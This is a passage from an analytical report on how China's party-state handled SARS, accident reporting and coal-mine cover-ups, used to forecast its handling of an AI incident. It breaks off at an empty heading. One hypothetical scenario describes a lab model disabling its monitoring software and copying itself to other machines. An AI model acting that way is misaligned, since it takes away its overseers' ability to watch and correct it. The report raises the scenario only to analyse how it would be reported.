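# What China's handling of SARS, the Tianjin explosion and COVID-19 predicts about its response to a serious AI incident

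## How China's party-state is organised to handle a crisis

The Chinese Communist Party governs China through its own committees and through a government that it directs. The party and government together are called the party-state. Since 2002 the party-state has faced several large crises, including the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, the explosion at the port of Tianjin in 2015 and the COVID-19 pandemic. These crises followed a similar sequence in which local officials held back bad news, the leadership in Beijing took over, officials lost their posts, and the authorities directed the whole party-state towards a single goal. Chinese companies and agencies now build and use artificial intelligence (AI) on a large scale. This report uses the record of past crises to predict how long bad news about a serious AI incident would take to surface, who would take control, who would take the blame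 and what would change afterwards.

### The centre and the localities

"The centre" is the usual name for the top leadership in Beijing. Its core is the Politburo Standing Committee, a seven-member body led by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since November 2012. The Standing Committee "makes all the big calls", according to the South China Morning Post's *How leading small groups help Xi Jinping*. Its members belong to the wider Politburo, whose members come from the much larger Central Committee. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the Central Committee's October 2026 meeting. On the government side, the premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which runs the ministries.

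China has four administrative levels below Beijing, down to the township, each with a Party committee and a government. The committee leads the government, and the committee's secretary is the area's real leader. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes the two lines of command that result, vertical (*tiao*) and territorial (*kuai*). The director of a city's health commission answers to the provincial health commission on the vertical line and to the city's Party secretary and mayor on the territorial line. The provincial commission gives non-binding professional guidance, while the city's leaders issue binding orders and the director's career depends on carrying them out. The director therefore normally follows the city when the two conflict.

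Beijing has kept this arrangement partly because local freedom to act helped drive economic growth from the 1980s onward, but it has also tried to limit that freedom. *China's "Soft" Centralization* (Mertha, 2005) examined an attempt to transfer control of regulators from cities and counties to the provinces. The attempt only partly worked, and divisions between ministries seemed to replace those between territories.

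Political scientists describe China's system as fragmented authoritarianism. *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (Perry, 2024) summarises this as a system in which ministries and territories with conflicting interests bargain over policy, and lower officials can delay or withhold information to keep superiors out of their affairs. Scholars disagree about whether the description still fits. Xi has tried to replace this system with what Perry calls "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined Party acts on the leader's will. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Lim, 2021) tested the change on one of Xi's signature policies, the integration of military and civilian industry. Xi set up a commission for it in 2017 and chaired it himself. Even so, Lim could not establish that the decentralised structure had gone, because the planning agency, the regulator of state-owned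 firms and the military appeared to have different goals.

Perry reviews a book on Wuhan by the political scientist Dali Yang, who blames persistent fragmentation for the way officials blocked and distorted news of COVID-19. If Yang is right, a stronger centre should hear bad news sooner. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, scholars covered in the same review, instead describe a party-state that has become an echo chamber, where officials make a show of agreeing with Xi and no longer argue about policy. By their account, more central power would make the problem worse.

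### What officials are judged on

Local leaders work to targets, some "hard" (binding and measurable) and others "soft". The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) describes economic growth as the most important hard target, and often a veto target, meaning that missing it outweighs success on others. Lv and colleagues rank social stability even higher, because a street protest at a sensitive moment can end a leader's career. The official term for preventing such unrest is "stability maintenance". An outbreak or a fatal accident threatens both growth and stability, because it frightens investors and shoppers and gives people something to protest about. Local leaders get much less credit for handling a health emergency well than for meeting these two goals.

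The evidence that economic growth earns officials promotion is weaker than it looks. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, studied provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 and found that having worked with central leaders raised their chances of promotion, but good economic results did not. They add that work achievement is only one of five dimensions in the formal appraisal, that ratings rest on the opinions of colleagues and superiors, and that ratings are not formally tied to promotion. Their statistics cover only provinces, so other factors may drive careers in cities and counties. The difference may matter little for whether officials report bad news, because a party secretary who relies on a patron has as much reason to avoid embarrassing that patron as one who relies on growth figures has to protect them.

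Beijing has lately been trying to change what officials count as success. *China shifts cadre-appraisal metrics away from pure GDP growth, resetting mindsets* (Chen, 2026) reported a five-month education campaign against debt, fraud and vanity projects that began in February 2026. In March the Politburo reviewed rules on local Party committees that call for the same "correct understanding" of performance and for stronger oversight (China Daily, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review regulations on work of local Party committees*, 2026). But each tier still assesses the officials one level below it, so local leaders who report a failure are still reporting it to the people who decide their careers.

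### The path of a piece of bad news

When COVID-19 appeared, the rules required a hospital with patients whose pneumonia no test could explain to convene experts within twelve hours. If the experts could not name the disease, the hospital had to report it at once through the direct reporting system, an online network built after SARS. Doctors could not log in themselves, so an office in the hospital, usually its public health department, made the entry. This alerted the district's disease control centre and added the case to a national database that the national disease control centre (China CDC) and the health ministry, called the National Health Commission, could view.

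According to *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (Swaine, 2020), the usual sequence begins when central authorities send a team to check what the locality has told them. A senior figure responsible for the field then decides whether to inform the top leaders, who usually act only after agreeing among themselves how serious the matter is.

The report could stop at almost any of these points:

- At the hospital, managers could telephone the district instead of using the network. The law punished concealment and late reporting, but Lv and colleagues found no penalty for bypassing the network itself.
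- At city level, leaders could require their own health commission to approve a case before anyone entered it. China CDC, which ran the network, was a technical body and could not order a hospital to report.
- In any emergency below the highest of four grades, the local government set the grade and decided when to warn the public. The National Health Commission could advise, inspect and train, but it could not overrule.
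- In Beijing, a visiting team that leaned on its local hosts could come back reassured, and a minister could wait for firmer evidence.

Some of these stops involve concealment, the deliberate withholding or falsifying of information. Others are delays caused by honest uncertainty or by a procedure that requires approvals in sequence. The two look alike from outside, and scholars weigh them differently. Lv and colleagues stress the motives of local leaders, while Swaine gives more weight to strict diagnostic criteria and level-by-level approval.

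Swaine notes that the reporting channel depends on the kind of crisis, so news of a factory explosion travels through other offices. Officials can withhold the death toll or the cause, but they can seldom hide the explosion itself because neighbours hear it. Top leaders may also learn of a crisis outside official channels, from the media or their own informal contacts, which is one reason a leak can matter more than an official report. Once top leaders respond, propaganda officials publish an approved account and suppress rival ones.

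### Leading groups

When the top leaders decide to act, they put one senior person in charge, usually as head of a leading group, a small body of senior officials that coordinates ministries and localities on a single issue. MERICS's *Xi's Control Room* counts thousands of these groups across all levels of administration. Miller's *More Already on the Central Committee's Leading Small Groups* (2014) cites a Chinese scholar who divides them into three kinds: permanent groups for broad fields such as foreign policy, groups with a fixed task such as preparing the Beijing Olympics, and short-lived groups for disasters and unrest. The short-lived groups are the most common. Premier Wen Jiabao led one after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake. Miller's earlier *The CCP Central Committee's Leading Small Groups* (2008) lists State Council groups for avian flu, for hand, foot and mouth disease, and for aircraft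 hijackings.

A leading group is easy to form because it has no budget, premises or standing rules. It cannot appoint its own members and has no legal authority to issue formal orders to other offices, so it depends on superior or related institutions to circulate binding documents. Its general office, a permanent staff inside the sponsoring institution, holds the everyday power and can assign work to other agencies. In a crisis, the centre may also send supervisors to the affected province to make sure local leaders comply.

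Jiang (2023), in *Leading Small Groups, Agency Coordination, and Policy Making in China*, compared 26 State Council groups formed between 2004 and 2015 and found that some coordinated much better than others, depending on the leader's authority and the depth of conflict between the agencies. A crisis group led by the premier or a member of the Standing Committee therefore starts with an advantage over one led by a minister.

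Xi has turned several permanent groups into central commissions, which have authority over both Party and state bodies. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* (Hope, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lists ten bodies that probably have this rank, including commissions for cyberspace and for science and technology, and reports that Xi heads five. In June 2025 the Politburo considered rules for the commissions, which must coordinate without "taking over others' functions", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025). Hope and colleagues thought the rules could mean either that Xi was tightening control or that other leaders were binding him to procedure. They noted that the announcement left out the customary reference to Xi as the Party's "core".

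Later events support the first reading. The October 2026 communique restores the phrase. Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Xi had purged two of the country's top generals and is widely expected to secure a fourth term as Party leader in 2027. Decisions in a crisis would very probably still go to Xi. That can speed up a response once he has spoken, but it also gives everyone below him a reason to wait. Perry cites Xi's complaint at the height of the pandemic that officials seemed unwilling to work without his instructions.

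### Forms of punishment

Officials who fail in a crisis can face three separate procedures. The first is Party discipline, which the Party's discipline inspection commissions enforce against Party members, with penalties ranging from a warning to loss of Party posts to expulsion. The second is administrative punishment, which affects the official's public job and can mean a demerit, a demotion or dismissal. The third is a criminal trial on a charge such as bribery or dereliction of duty, which can end in prison. One person may go through all three, typically losing Party membership and public office before trial. Superiors can also remove someone from a post. Removal looks dramatic in the news but need not carry a formal penalty, and some officials later return in other jobs.

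Discipline has grown much harsher under Xi, whose anti-corruption campaign has led to sanctions against more than four million officials, by Perry's count. The October 2026 meeting adopted a further resolution on what the Party calls full and rigorous self-governance. Harsher discipline could lead officials to report accidents if they expect to be punished for hiding them, or to hide accidents if they expect to be punished for the accidents themselves.

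### Three AI incidents and six points of comparison

A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes deaths, large economic damage or a loss of human control over the system. Three imagined examples show how much such events can differ.

The first scenario is a visible accident with deaths. A faulty software update sends a city's driverless taxis through red lights, and several people die in front of witnesses with phones. The second is a cyber incident that crosses borders. AI agents run by a Chinese company break into hospital networks in several countries, so foreign governments hold evidence that Beijing cannot suppress. The third is a loss of control inside a laboratory. A model under test disables its monitoring software and copies itself to other machines. Staff regain control after two days, nobody is harmed, and only a few dozen employees know. Some writers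 argue that China is unusually prone to an AI catastrophe. Weak reporting to higher authorities would matter most in the laboratory case, because no patient, neighbour or foreign government could notice the incident.

Six things can be compared from one crisis to the next:

1. Upward reporting: how long the news took to reach the centre, and where it stopped.
2. Public disclosure: when the authorities told the public, and how much of it was true.
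3. What forced disclosure: a leak, a foreign government, the death toll or a decision in Beijing.
4. Central takeover: who took charge, through what body, and how soon.
5. Punishment: who lost a post, Party membership or liberty, and how high the blame reached.
6. Later reform: which laws and institutions changed, and whether they worked the next time.

SARS, Tianjin and COVID-19 are the main cases because all three grew too large for a province to manage alone and left a long public record. SARS and COVID-19 were both epidemics of a new respiratory disease, and China built its direct reporting system between them, so comparing them comes closest to testing whether the party-state learns. SARS happened mostly under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and the other two under Xi. Tianjin was a sudden explosion at a company's warehouse, which makes it more like the taxi accident than an epidemic is.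 The laboratory incident is most like the first weeks of an outbreak, when only a few doctors and officials know about it. The sample is biased towards crises that became public, because an accident that officials successfully hid would not appear in it.

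## SARS, November 2002 to July 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was unknown when the first patients fell ill in Guangdong province, in southern China, in November 2002. It reached about 30 countries before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. For five months Chinese officials hid the outbreak or played it down. Then, within one week in April, China's leaders ordered honest reporting, removed two senior officials and put a vice premier in charge. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang reconstructed these events in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

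### Guangdong and the secret report

The first known case appeared in the city of Foshan on 16 November 2002. By mid-December local health workers had noticed a strange disease, and on 2 January experts visiting Heyuan, another city in the province, concluded that a virus was causing it. A doctor treating a patient from Heyuan in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, reported the illness to the local anti-epidemic station. The news apparently passed from there to the provincial health bureau and the Ministry of Health, because a ministry team reached Guangzhou on 20 January, nine weeks after the first case. Huang thinks the health system did relatively well up to this point.

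Secrecy rules then slowed the response. Experts from the ministry and the province investigated patients in the city of Zhongshan and sent the provincial health bureau a report on 27 January. The report was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday. Guangdong's epidemic peaked in the first week of February. The marking also prevented the province's health officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or Hong Kong.

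The three lost days probably mattered less than they seem to, because the report did not mention that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. Someone who read it promptly would have learned little about how to protect hospital staff. By the end of February, health workers made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases.

Two laws gave officials further reason to keep quiet. Regulations under the State Secrets Law classified any outbreak of infectious disease as a secret until the Ministry of Health announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. The 1989 law on infectious diseases listed the illnesses that officials had to report, and the list did not include atypical pneumonia, the name doctors then used for SARS.

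The public found out from text messages about a "deadly flu" that spread through Guangzhou on 8 February. Two days later the local media carried a notice that acknowledged the disease and recommended vinegar fumes as a disinfectant. Shoppers emptied pharmacies of antibiotics, and some cities ran out of vinegar. At a press conference on 11 February, provincial officials reported 305 cases and admitted that they had no effective drug. The city government announced the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. Beijing passed on a similar assurance, and the World Health Organization's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), a notice published on 14 February, repeated it along with a figure of five deaths.

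*China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* says the Guangdong government reported to the central government on 8 February, the day the text messages began. By then, the ministry's experts had been in the province for almost three weeks. If both dates are right, the news reached Beijing through the health system well before the province's leaders reported it. But the health system had no power to make anyone act on it.

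Tony Saich (2008), in *Dealing with Public Health Crises and Pandemics*, argues that Guangdong's leaders suppressed the news in January mainly to protect holiday spending. On 14 February the province's Party secretary, Zhang Dejiang, ordered officials to teach the public not to believe or spread rumours. On 23 February, after some newspapers began to question the official response, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped all reporting on the outbreak. That ban was concealment, although honest uncertainty and slow procedure can explain much of what happened in January.

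### Beijing during the change of government

The Party made Hu Jintao its general secretary in November 2002, and in March 2003 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, met to install a new government under Premier Wen Jiabao. According to Saich, no senior official could act while preparing for the congress, and censors were stricter than usual. Joseph Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, written a few weeks after the reversal, adds that it was unclear who was in charge because Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still headed the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

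SARS reached Beijing just as the congress opened. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) describes two early patients. One was a businesswoman who had fallen ill while travelling in Guangdong. Staff at two Beijing hospitals treated her without protective equipment because nobody yet suspected SARS, and ten of them caught it. The other was a 72-year-old man who had visited a relative in a Hong Kong hospital and flew to Beijing on 15 March. Investigators later traced at least 59 cases in Beijing to him. Guangdong had been unable to warn hospitals in Beijing or Hong Kong.

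Saich reports that on 9 March ministry officials told the heads of Beijing's main hospitals about the disease and instructed them not to make it public. When WHO issued a global warning on 15 March, the Propaganda Department told Chinese media to ignore it. According to Huang, city authorities meanwhile kept the scale of the outbreak from both the top leadership and the public.

The army's hospitals made the true number even harder to find. Only 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals belonged to the army, but they treated many of the first patients and answered to the military rather than to the city or the Ministry of Health. James Mulvenon explains in *The Crucible of Tragedy*, a 2003 study of relations between the Party and the army, that military and civilian offices could exchange information only at the highest levels. The virus appeared first in the army's elite No. 301 Hospital and spread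 to No. 302 and No. 309, and none of them gave its numbers to the city. Wen complained about this when he visited China CDC on 7 April. The agency's director reportedly replied that Beijing would have had no epidemic if the agency had controlled the military hospitals from the start.

The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, had little power to force disclosure of the SARS figures. He was an ordinary member of the Central Committee, while Beijing's Party secretary, Liu Qi, sat in the Politburo. The city refused the ministry's help because it believed it could cope alone. Zhang had also been a military doctor and Jiang Zemin's personal physician. Fewsmith concludes that Zhang apparently knew what the military hospitals were doing but could not stop it.

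On 2 April the State Council held its first known meeting on SARS. After a briefing from Zhang's ministry, it declared that the disease was under effective control. It also set up a leading group headed by Zhang, which left the official whose figures were wrong responsible for correcting them. The next day Zhang told journalists that Beijing had 12 cases, all infected elsewhere. On 6 April Wen invited foreigners to visit China for tourism and business.

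### Jiang Yanyong's letter

Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired 71-year-old surgeon at No. 301 Hospital, saw the minister's statement on television. He called colleagues at other military hospitals, and on 4 April he sent a signed letter to China Central Television and the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. Neither used it. A copy reached Susan Jakes, a TIME correspondent, on 8 April. Jakes recalls in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023) that she met him that afternoon in a hotel tea house and offered him anonymity. He refused because he thought people would be more likely to believe a letter with his name on it.

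TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) appeared the same night. It quoted the letter's claim that No. 309 Hospital alone had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. The letter also described the order to stay silent during the congress, which a second doctor confirmed. Few other witnesses were as senior as Jiang Yanyong, whose rank was equivalent to that of an American major general. After he spoke to dozens of reporters, the military told him to stop.

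His letter did not end the concealment. On 9 April a vice minister of health announced 22 cases in Beijing and insisted that this time the numbers were correct. Six days later, when WHO inspectors were due at No. 309 Hospital, doctors moved 40 patients to a hotel on its grounds. TIME's *Tale Of Two Countries* reports that the China-Japan Friendship Hospital put 31 patients into ambulances and drove them around the city until the inspectors left. On 16 April PBS (2003) quoted Alan Schnur of WHO's Beijing office, who gave his own estimate based on what health workers had told him. The official figures for Beijing were far below his estimate and the other outside counts.

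| Date in April 2003 | Official total for Beijing | Count from another source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases, 3 deaths | |
| 8 April | 19 cases, 4 deaths | 60 patients and 7 deaths at one hospital (Jiang Yanyong, in TIME) |
| 9 April | 22 cases, 4 deaths | At least 120 patients at three military hospitals (Jiang Yanyong, in Mulvenon) |
| 16 April | 37 cases | 100 to 200 cases (Schnur, in PBS) |
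| 20 April | 339 cases | |

### The reversal of 17 to 23 April

Wen's language had begun to change by 13 April, when he told a national meeting that the situation remained extremely grave. On 17 April Hu convened the Politburo Standing Committee, which ordered officials to report cases accurately and on time and warned them against covering anything up. The Ministry of Health added SARS to the list of diseases that hospitals must report, and each province now had to submit its daily figures by noon the next day. Lower officials had hardly responded to the State Council's meeting two weeks earlier. Huang attributes the difference to the Party's ability to make its priorities unmistakable to the government below it.

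A joint team led by Liu Qi took over the response in the capital. Its deputies were Beijing mayor Meng Xuenong, Zhang and a general from the army's logistics department, so for the first time one body covered the city, the ministry and the military hospitals.

On the morning of 20 April, officials were still telling foreign reporters that Zhang and Meng would appear at that day's press conference, but neither came. A vice minister announced that Beijing had 339 cases (346 according to Mulvenon), about nine times the previous figure. News followed that both men had lost their posts. Fewsmith infers that the leadership decided to remove them at the last minute, since it had given both men new duties only days before.

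Their replacements had more political influence. Wu Yi, a vice premier who had helped negotiate China's entry to the World Trade Organization, took over the health ministry, and Wang Qishan, a former banker with strong family connections in the Party, became mayor. On 23 April the State Council set up a national SARS headquarters, with Wu as commander-in-chief, and a fund of 2 billion yuan (about $250 million). Provinces, cities and counties created their own headquarters. In three weeks, command had passed from a minister to a Politburo member responsible for one city, and then to a vice premier leading the national response.

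### Mobilisation

The State Council sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to search records for unreported cases. By 8 May superiors had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials for a slack response, and by the end of the month they had disciplined close to 1,000. Local leaders who had been afraid to report an outbreak now feared seeming too lax, so they sealed villages, apartment blocks and university campuses. Almost every village put up a roadside booth to examine anyone entering or leaving. Hu declared a "people's war" against the disease on 1 May.

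In Beijing, the authorities closed schools, restricted travel and opened more than 60 fever clinics. They quarantined 30,172 close contacts of patients for two weeks each. Builders put up a 1,000-bed hospital in eight days at Xiaotangshan, on the outskirts of the city, and it took in its first patients on 1 May. The military, which had been hiding patients in mid-April, assigned 1,200 medical staff to the city's SARS hospitals.

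Daily admissions in Beijing passed 100 in the second half of April and fell during May. Liang and colleagues, several of whom worked for Beijing's health bureau, credit the decline to the whole set of measures, from early detection and isolation to quarantine and community mobilisation. Their study describes a single city in which everything changed at almost the same time, so it cannot show how much the village booths or the mass quarantine added to better infection control in hospitals. That matters because hospitals had been the main places where the virus spread, and health workers in more than 70 of them fell ill.

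The campaign also caused problems. In late April thousands of residents of a town near Tianjin ransacked a building that they believed would house SARS patients, after officials had told them nothing about the plan. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading "rumours" by phone or internet. At the start of June, Shanghai was still quarantining healthy travellers from Beijing for ten days. Officials had to sign pledges making them personally responsible for cases in their area, which gave them a new reason to lie. Huang notes that reported case numbers soon fell when superiors demanded fewer cases.

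The military did not become fully open. In mid-May, WHO complained that it was still withholding details about infected soldiers, who made up an estimated 8 percent of China's cases. Around the same time, General Liao Xilong, the head of army logistics, said there were no cases in the ranks.

By 24 June, when WHO lifted its advice against travel to Beijing, mainland China had reported 5,327 cases and 348 deaths, according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. Beijing accounted for 2,521 of the probable cases. Worldwide, governments had identified 8,439 cases and 812 deaths by early July. The last two patients in China left hospital on 16 August.

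### Why the leadership changed course

No record of what the Standing Committee said on 17 April is public, so every explanation of the reversal rests on the order of events and on what the leaders stood to gain. Jakes gives much of the credit to the whistleblower, Jiang Yanyong, writing in *The doctor who blew the whistle on China's SARS epidemic* that without him the government might not have been forced to deal honestly with the disease. His figures came from named hospitals, so reporters and WHO could check them, and other doctors began to talk after he did. But Wen was already complaining about the military's silence on 7 April, a day before TIME published. The leadership then waited nine days after publication to change course, and hospitals went on hiding patients during that time.

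Saich puts more weight on pressure from abroad. He thinks that without WHO and the loss of prominent events such as a World Economic Forum summit and a Rolling Stones concert, the leaders would probably have kept reassuring the public while fighting the virus in private. The timing partly supports him. Beijing first admitted that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong on 25 March, three days after a WHO team arrived. But when WHO advised travellers on 2 April to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong, Beijing responded with the minister's false assurance. Foreign pressure could evidently lead Beijing to deceive more convincingly as well as to tell the truth, at least until outsiders had their own figures.

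Hu and Wen also had political reasons to change course. They had only just taken office, and China Brief's *SARS Crisis* observed at the time that Hu did not, on the surface, need to take personal responsibility for the cover-up. The Financial Times article *The Real Fallout From China's Chernobyl* predicted that a quick victory over SARS would greatly raise the new leaders' prestige. Mulvenon reads the two dismissals as a trade, in which Jiang Zemin's camp lost Zhang and Hu's camp lost Meng. That may explain who was dismissed, but it explains the new openness less convincingly. Wen had publicly vouched for China's safety two weeks earlier, and the choice of Wu and Wang suggests the leadership wanted people who could make local offices obey.

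Finally, the outbreak was getting out of control. Cases in Beijing rose quickly between 16 and 19 April, and the May Day holiday, when tens of millions of people would normally travel, was less than two weeks away. The leadership cut the holiday from seven days to one. The rise in cases and the approaching holiday best explain the timing, but they explain the decision to publish true figures less well. A government can isolate patients without announcing how many there are, although it can hardly quarantine a city's residents without telling them why.

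Most likely, the spread of the disease made secrecy damaging, outsiders with credible numbers made it useless, and leaders new to their posts could abandon the earlier account with less harm to themselves. After his warning to two television stations had achieved nothing, Jiang Yanyong's letter mattered because it reached people who could act on it. One employee's true account of an accident inside an AI laboratory would carry much less weight, with no patients or inspectors to confirm it.

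### What happened to the people involved

Official media briefly called Jiang Yanyong a hero, and *Beijing Weekly* put him on its cover in June. By the end of that month, the authorities had warned journalists and academics not to analyse how the government had handled SARS. In February 2004 he wrote to China's leaders again, this time asking them to reverse the official verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, whose victims he had treated. The authorities detained him and his wife, and kept him under surveillance of varying strictness for the rest of his life. When he died in March 2023, Jakes could find no mention of it in official Chinese media.

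The officials blamed all ranked below the Politburo. Beijing's mayor lost his job, but Liu Qi, who outranked him as the city's Party secretary, kept his. Mulvenon attributes this to Liu's closeness to Jiang Zemin. Zhang Dejiang remained in charge of Guangdong and joined the Standing Committee in 2012.

Before 2003, dismissal had not always ended an official's career. Ding Guan'gen lost the railways ministry in 1988 after a series of train accidents and then ran the Propaganda Department for a decade, helped, as Fewsmith notes, by being Deng Xiaoping's bridge partner. After 2003, Zhang Wenkang never led a ministry again, but Meng Xuenong was back in government within a year, in the office managing a project to carry water from southern China to the north. By early 2008 he was governor of Shanxi. He resigned that September, after a mine-waste dam collapsed there and killed more than 250 people.

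## New emergency laws and old incentives to hide accidents, 2003 to 2014

During SARS the health ministry could not get true figures from Beijing's hospitals, and for months no single office could direct everyone involved in the response. Between 2003 and 2007 the State Council and the national legislature wrote regulations, plans and a general emergency law to fix both problems. They did much less to change how superiors judged local leaders, who still had strong reasons to hide accidents.

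### From the SARS regulations to the Emergency Response Law

The State Council issued regulations on public health emergencies in May 2003, while Beijing's hospitals were still treating SARS patients. A hospital that found an outbreak of unexplained disease now had two hours to tell the county health office. A province that received such a report had one hour to tell the Ministry of Health. The regulations forbade anyone to conceal, delay or falsify a report.

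The direct reporting system began on 1 January 2004. Until then, according to Lv and colleagues, reports of infectious disease had passed from one level of government to the next once a month. Now health officials in Beijing could see a case as soon as a hospital entered it. An amendment to the infectious diseases law gave the network a legal basis later that year. Under a 2015 standard, hospitals were to enter any unknown infectious disease within two hours, but the standard did not have the force of law, and Wuhan's hospitals bypassed the network in 2019.

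For other kinds of emergency, Beijing began with the "one office, four committees" arrangement of December 2005, which Suttmeier (2011) describes in *China's Management of Environmental Crises*. The office was a National Emergency Management Office inside the State Council. The committees, under a vice premier, dealt with natural disasters, industrial accidents, health and food emergencies, and public security. The State Council also drew up a master plan for emergencies. Beneath it were 25 plans for particular events, such as floods, nuclear accidents and telecommunications failures, and another 80 for central departments. Provinces and cities then wrote their own plans.

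Officials call the whole design "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is this hierarchy of emergency plans, and the three systems are the institutions that respond, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them authority. According to *The disaster and emergency management system in China*, most of the plans focused more on responding to an event than on preparing for one or recovering from it.

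In August 2007 the National People's Congress completed the legal part with the *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2007), which took effect that November. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security, and divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparation, which includes risk assessments, plans, drills and stockpiles.
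2. Monitoring and early warning, when officials collect information and decide whether to alert the public.
3. Emergency handling and rescue.
4. Rehabilitation and reconstruction, which includes finding out what went wrong.

Beijing has since applied the same four phases to AI.

The law both centralises and localises control of information. Article 37 tells the State Council to build a national information system for emergencies and local governments to connect theirs to it, but Article 4 of the Chinese text makes management by the locality the main principle. One good reason for that principle, Lv and colleagues explain, was that the health authorities, who led the response to SARS, had struggled with an emergency that involved many other parts of the government. An accident in December 2003 was another. A gas well blew out in Kaixian county, in the municipality of Chongqing, and released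 hydrogen sulphide that killed more than 200 people. The drilling company was state-owned and ranked too high for the county to supervise, so the standard procedure was to notify the municipality, and the county government heard only an hour and a half after the release began.

Giving local governments more power shortened such delays, but their control over grading and public warnings also made concealment easier. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two reforms undermined each other, because the reporting network was supposed to bypass local leaders but depended on hospitals that took orders from them.

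Not every crisis leads to reform on this scale. *Legitimizing Postcrisis Policy Change* (2022) compared what national leaders said about SARS, the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Major change followed when leaders acknowledged the crisis, admitted that existing arrangements had failed and made specific proposals. When they played a crisis down or blamed outside forces, little changed. The admission may signal reform more than cause it, since leaders who have already decided on reform have a reason to say the old system failed. It is still a useful early indicator of whether reform will follow.

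The new system had its first large tests in 2008. Heavy snow began to hit southern and central China on 10 January, but the Emergency Management Office did not start coordinating the response until 22 January. Six days later the State Council placed a temporary command centre above it. The response to the Sichuan earthquake that May was much quicker, and most observers thought coordination had improved, but a temporary headquarters again took command and the permanent office worked under it. In both emergencies China's leaders still preferred the kind of improvised group they had used against SARS. The earthquake was an easy test of reporting, because no local official could have hidden it.

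### Death ceilings

These laws required officials to report emergencies, but a programme that began in 2004 gave them a stronger reason not to report some accidents. Beijing set every province a yearly limit on deaths for each category of accident, and going over a limit hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studied whether these "death ceilings" made people safer or only changed the reported figures.

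Fisman and Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with the ceilings they had to stay under. Suppose a province's ceiling is 100 deaths of a certain kind. If officials report honestly, totals of 99 and 101 should be about equally common across many provinces and years, because nobody can control fatal accidents that precisely. If officials adjust the count, totals will bunch at or just below 100, and few will fall just above it. Fisman and Wang found this pattern in every category of accidental death.

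They call the pattern "suggestive of manipulation", and the method supports little more than that. A province near its limit in November could also close its most dangerous mines until January, which would save lives and produce a similar break. Such caution probably explains some of the bunching, but it is unlikely to explain a sharp break in every category, including any that officials have little direct control over. The method cannot identify which reports were false or who changed them. It also misses false counts that are far from the limit, so it gives no total for hidden deaths.

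Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. They think this shows that incentives at different levels reinforce each other. That may well be right, but the decline comes from the same official figures, and city officials with more to lose from a death also had more reason not to report it.

### How mines hid their dead

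Investigations of individual mines provide direct evidence, which the statistics do not. Under rules from 2007, a mine manager has one hour to report a fatal accident to the county's mine safety office. The death toll then determines how far up the report goes and who investigates, although injuries and economic losses can also put an accident in a higher class.

| Deaths | Level of mine safety office that must hear of it | Investigator |
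|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | National | State Council |
| 10 to 29 | National | Provincial government |
| 3 to 9 | Provincial | Prefecture (city) government |
| Fewer than 3 | Prefecture | County government |

*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) lists 180 exposed cover-ups, most of them after 2010, drawn from official investigations, court judgments and news reports. In 153 cases the mine hid the accident entirely. In the other 27 it reported too few deaths, and in 25 of those the false number lowered the accident by exactly one severity class. After an explosion killed 36 people at the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin province in March 2013, the first report gave 29 deaths, one short of the 30 that would bring in the State Council.

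Local authorities took part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups, including four of the five in which at least 30 people died. A bigger accident threatens officials of higher rank, so more officials have a reason to help hide it. Mine owners also bought silence. After three miners died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in September 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each death but held back part of it until the secret had lasted five months. The families declared that the men had died of a stomach disease. At the Lijiawa mine in Hebei, where 34 miners and a rescuer died in July 2008, managers moved bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, and the accident stayed secret for 85 days.

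Only 27 percent of the cover-ups were discovered within two days, when rescuers might still have saved someone. About 5 percent lasted more than a year. These figures understate how long accidents can stay hidden, because the study's sample leaves out every cover-up that succeeded. Most of the cases (68 percent) happened at mines with all the required licences, not at illegal pits, so large, regulated AI companies may hide accidents too.

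The law allowed up to three years in prison for concealing an accident, and up to seven in the worst cases. Yang and colleagues found 80 official investigation reports that listed penalties. Authorities fined the company in 84 percent of these cases and sent someone to the courts in 61 percent, but closed or suspended the mine in only 11 percent. The researchers consider these penalties lenient. Managers risked prison, but a mine that concealed an accident usually kept producing coal even if the concealment was discovered.

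### Which officials pay

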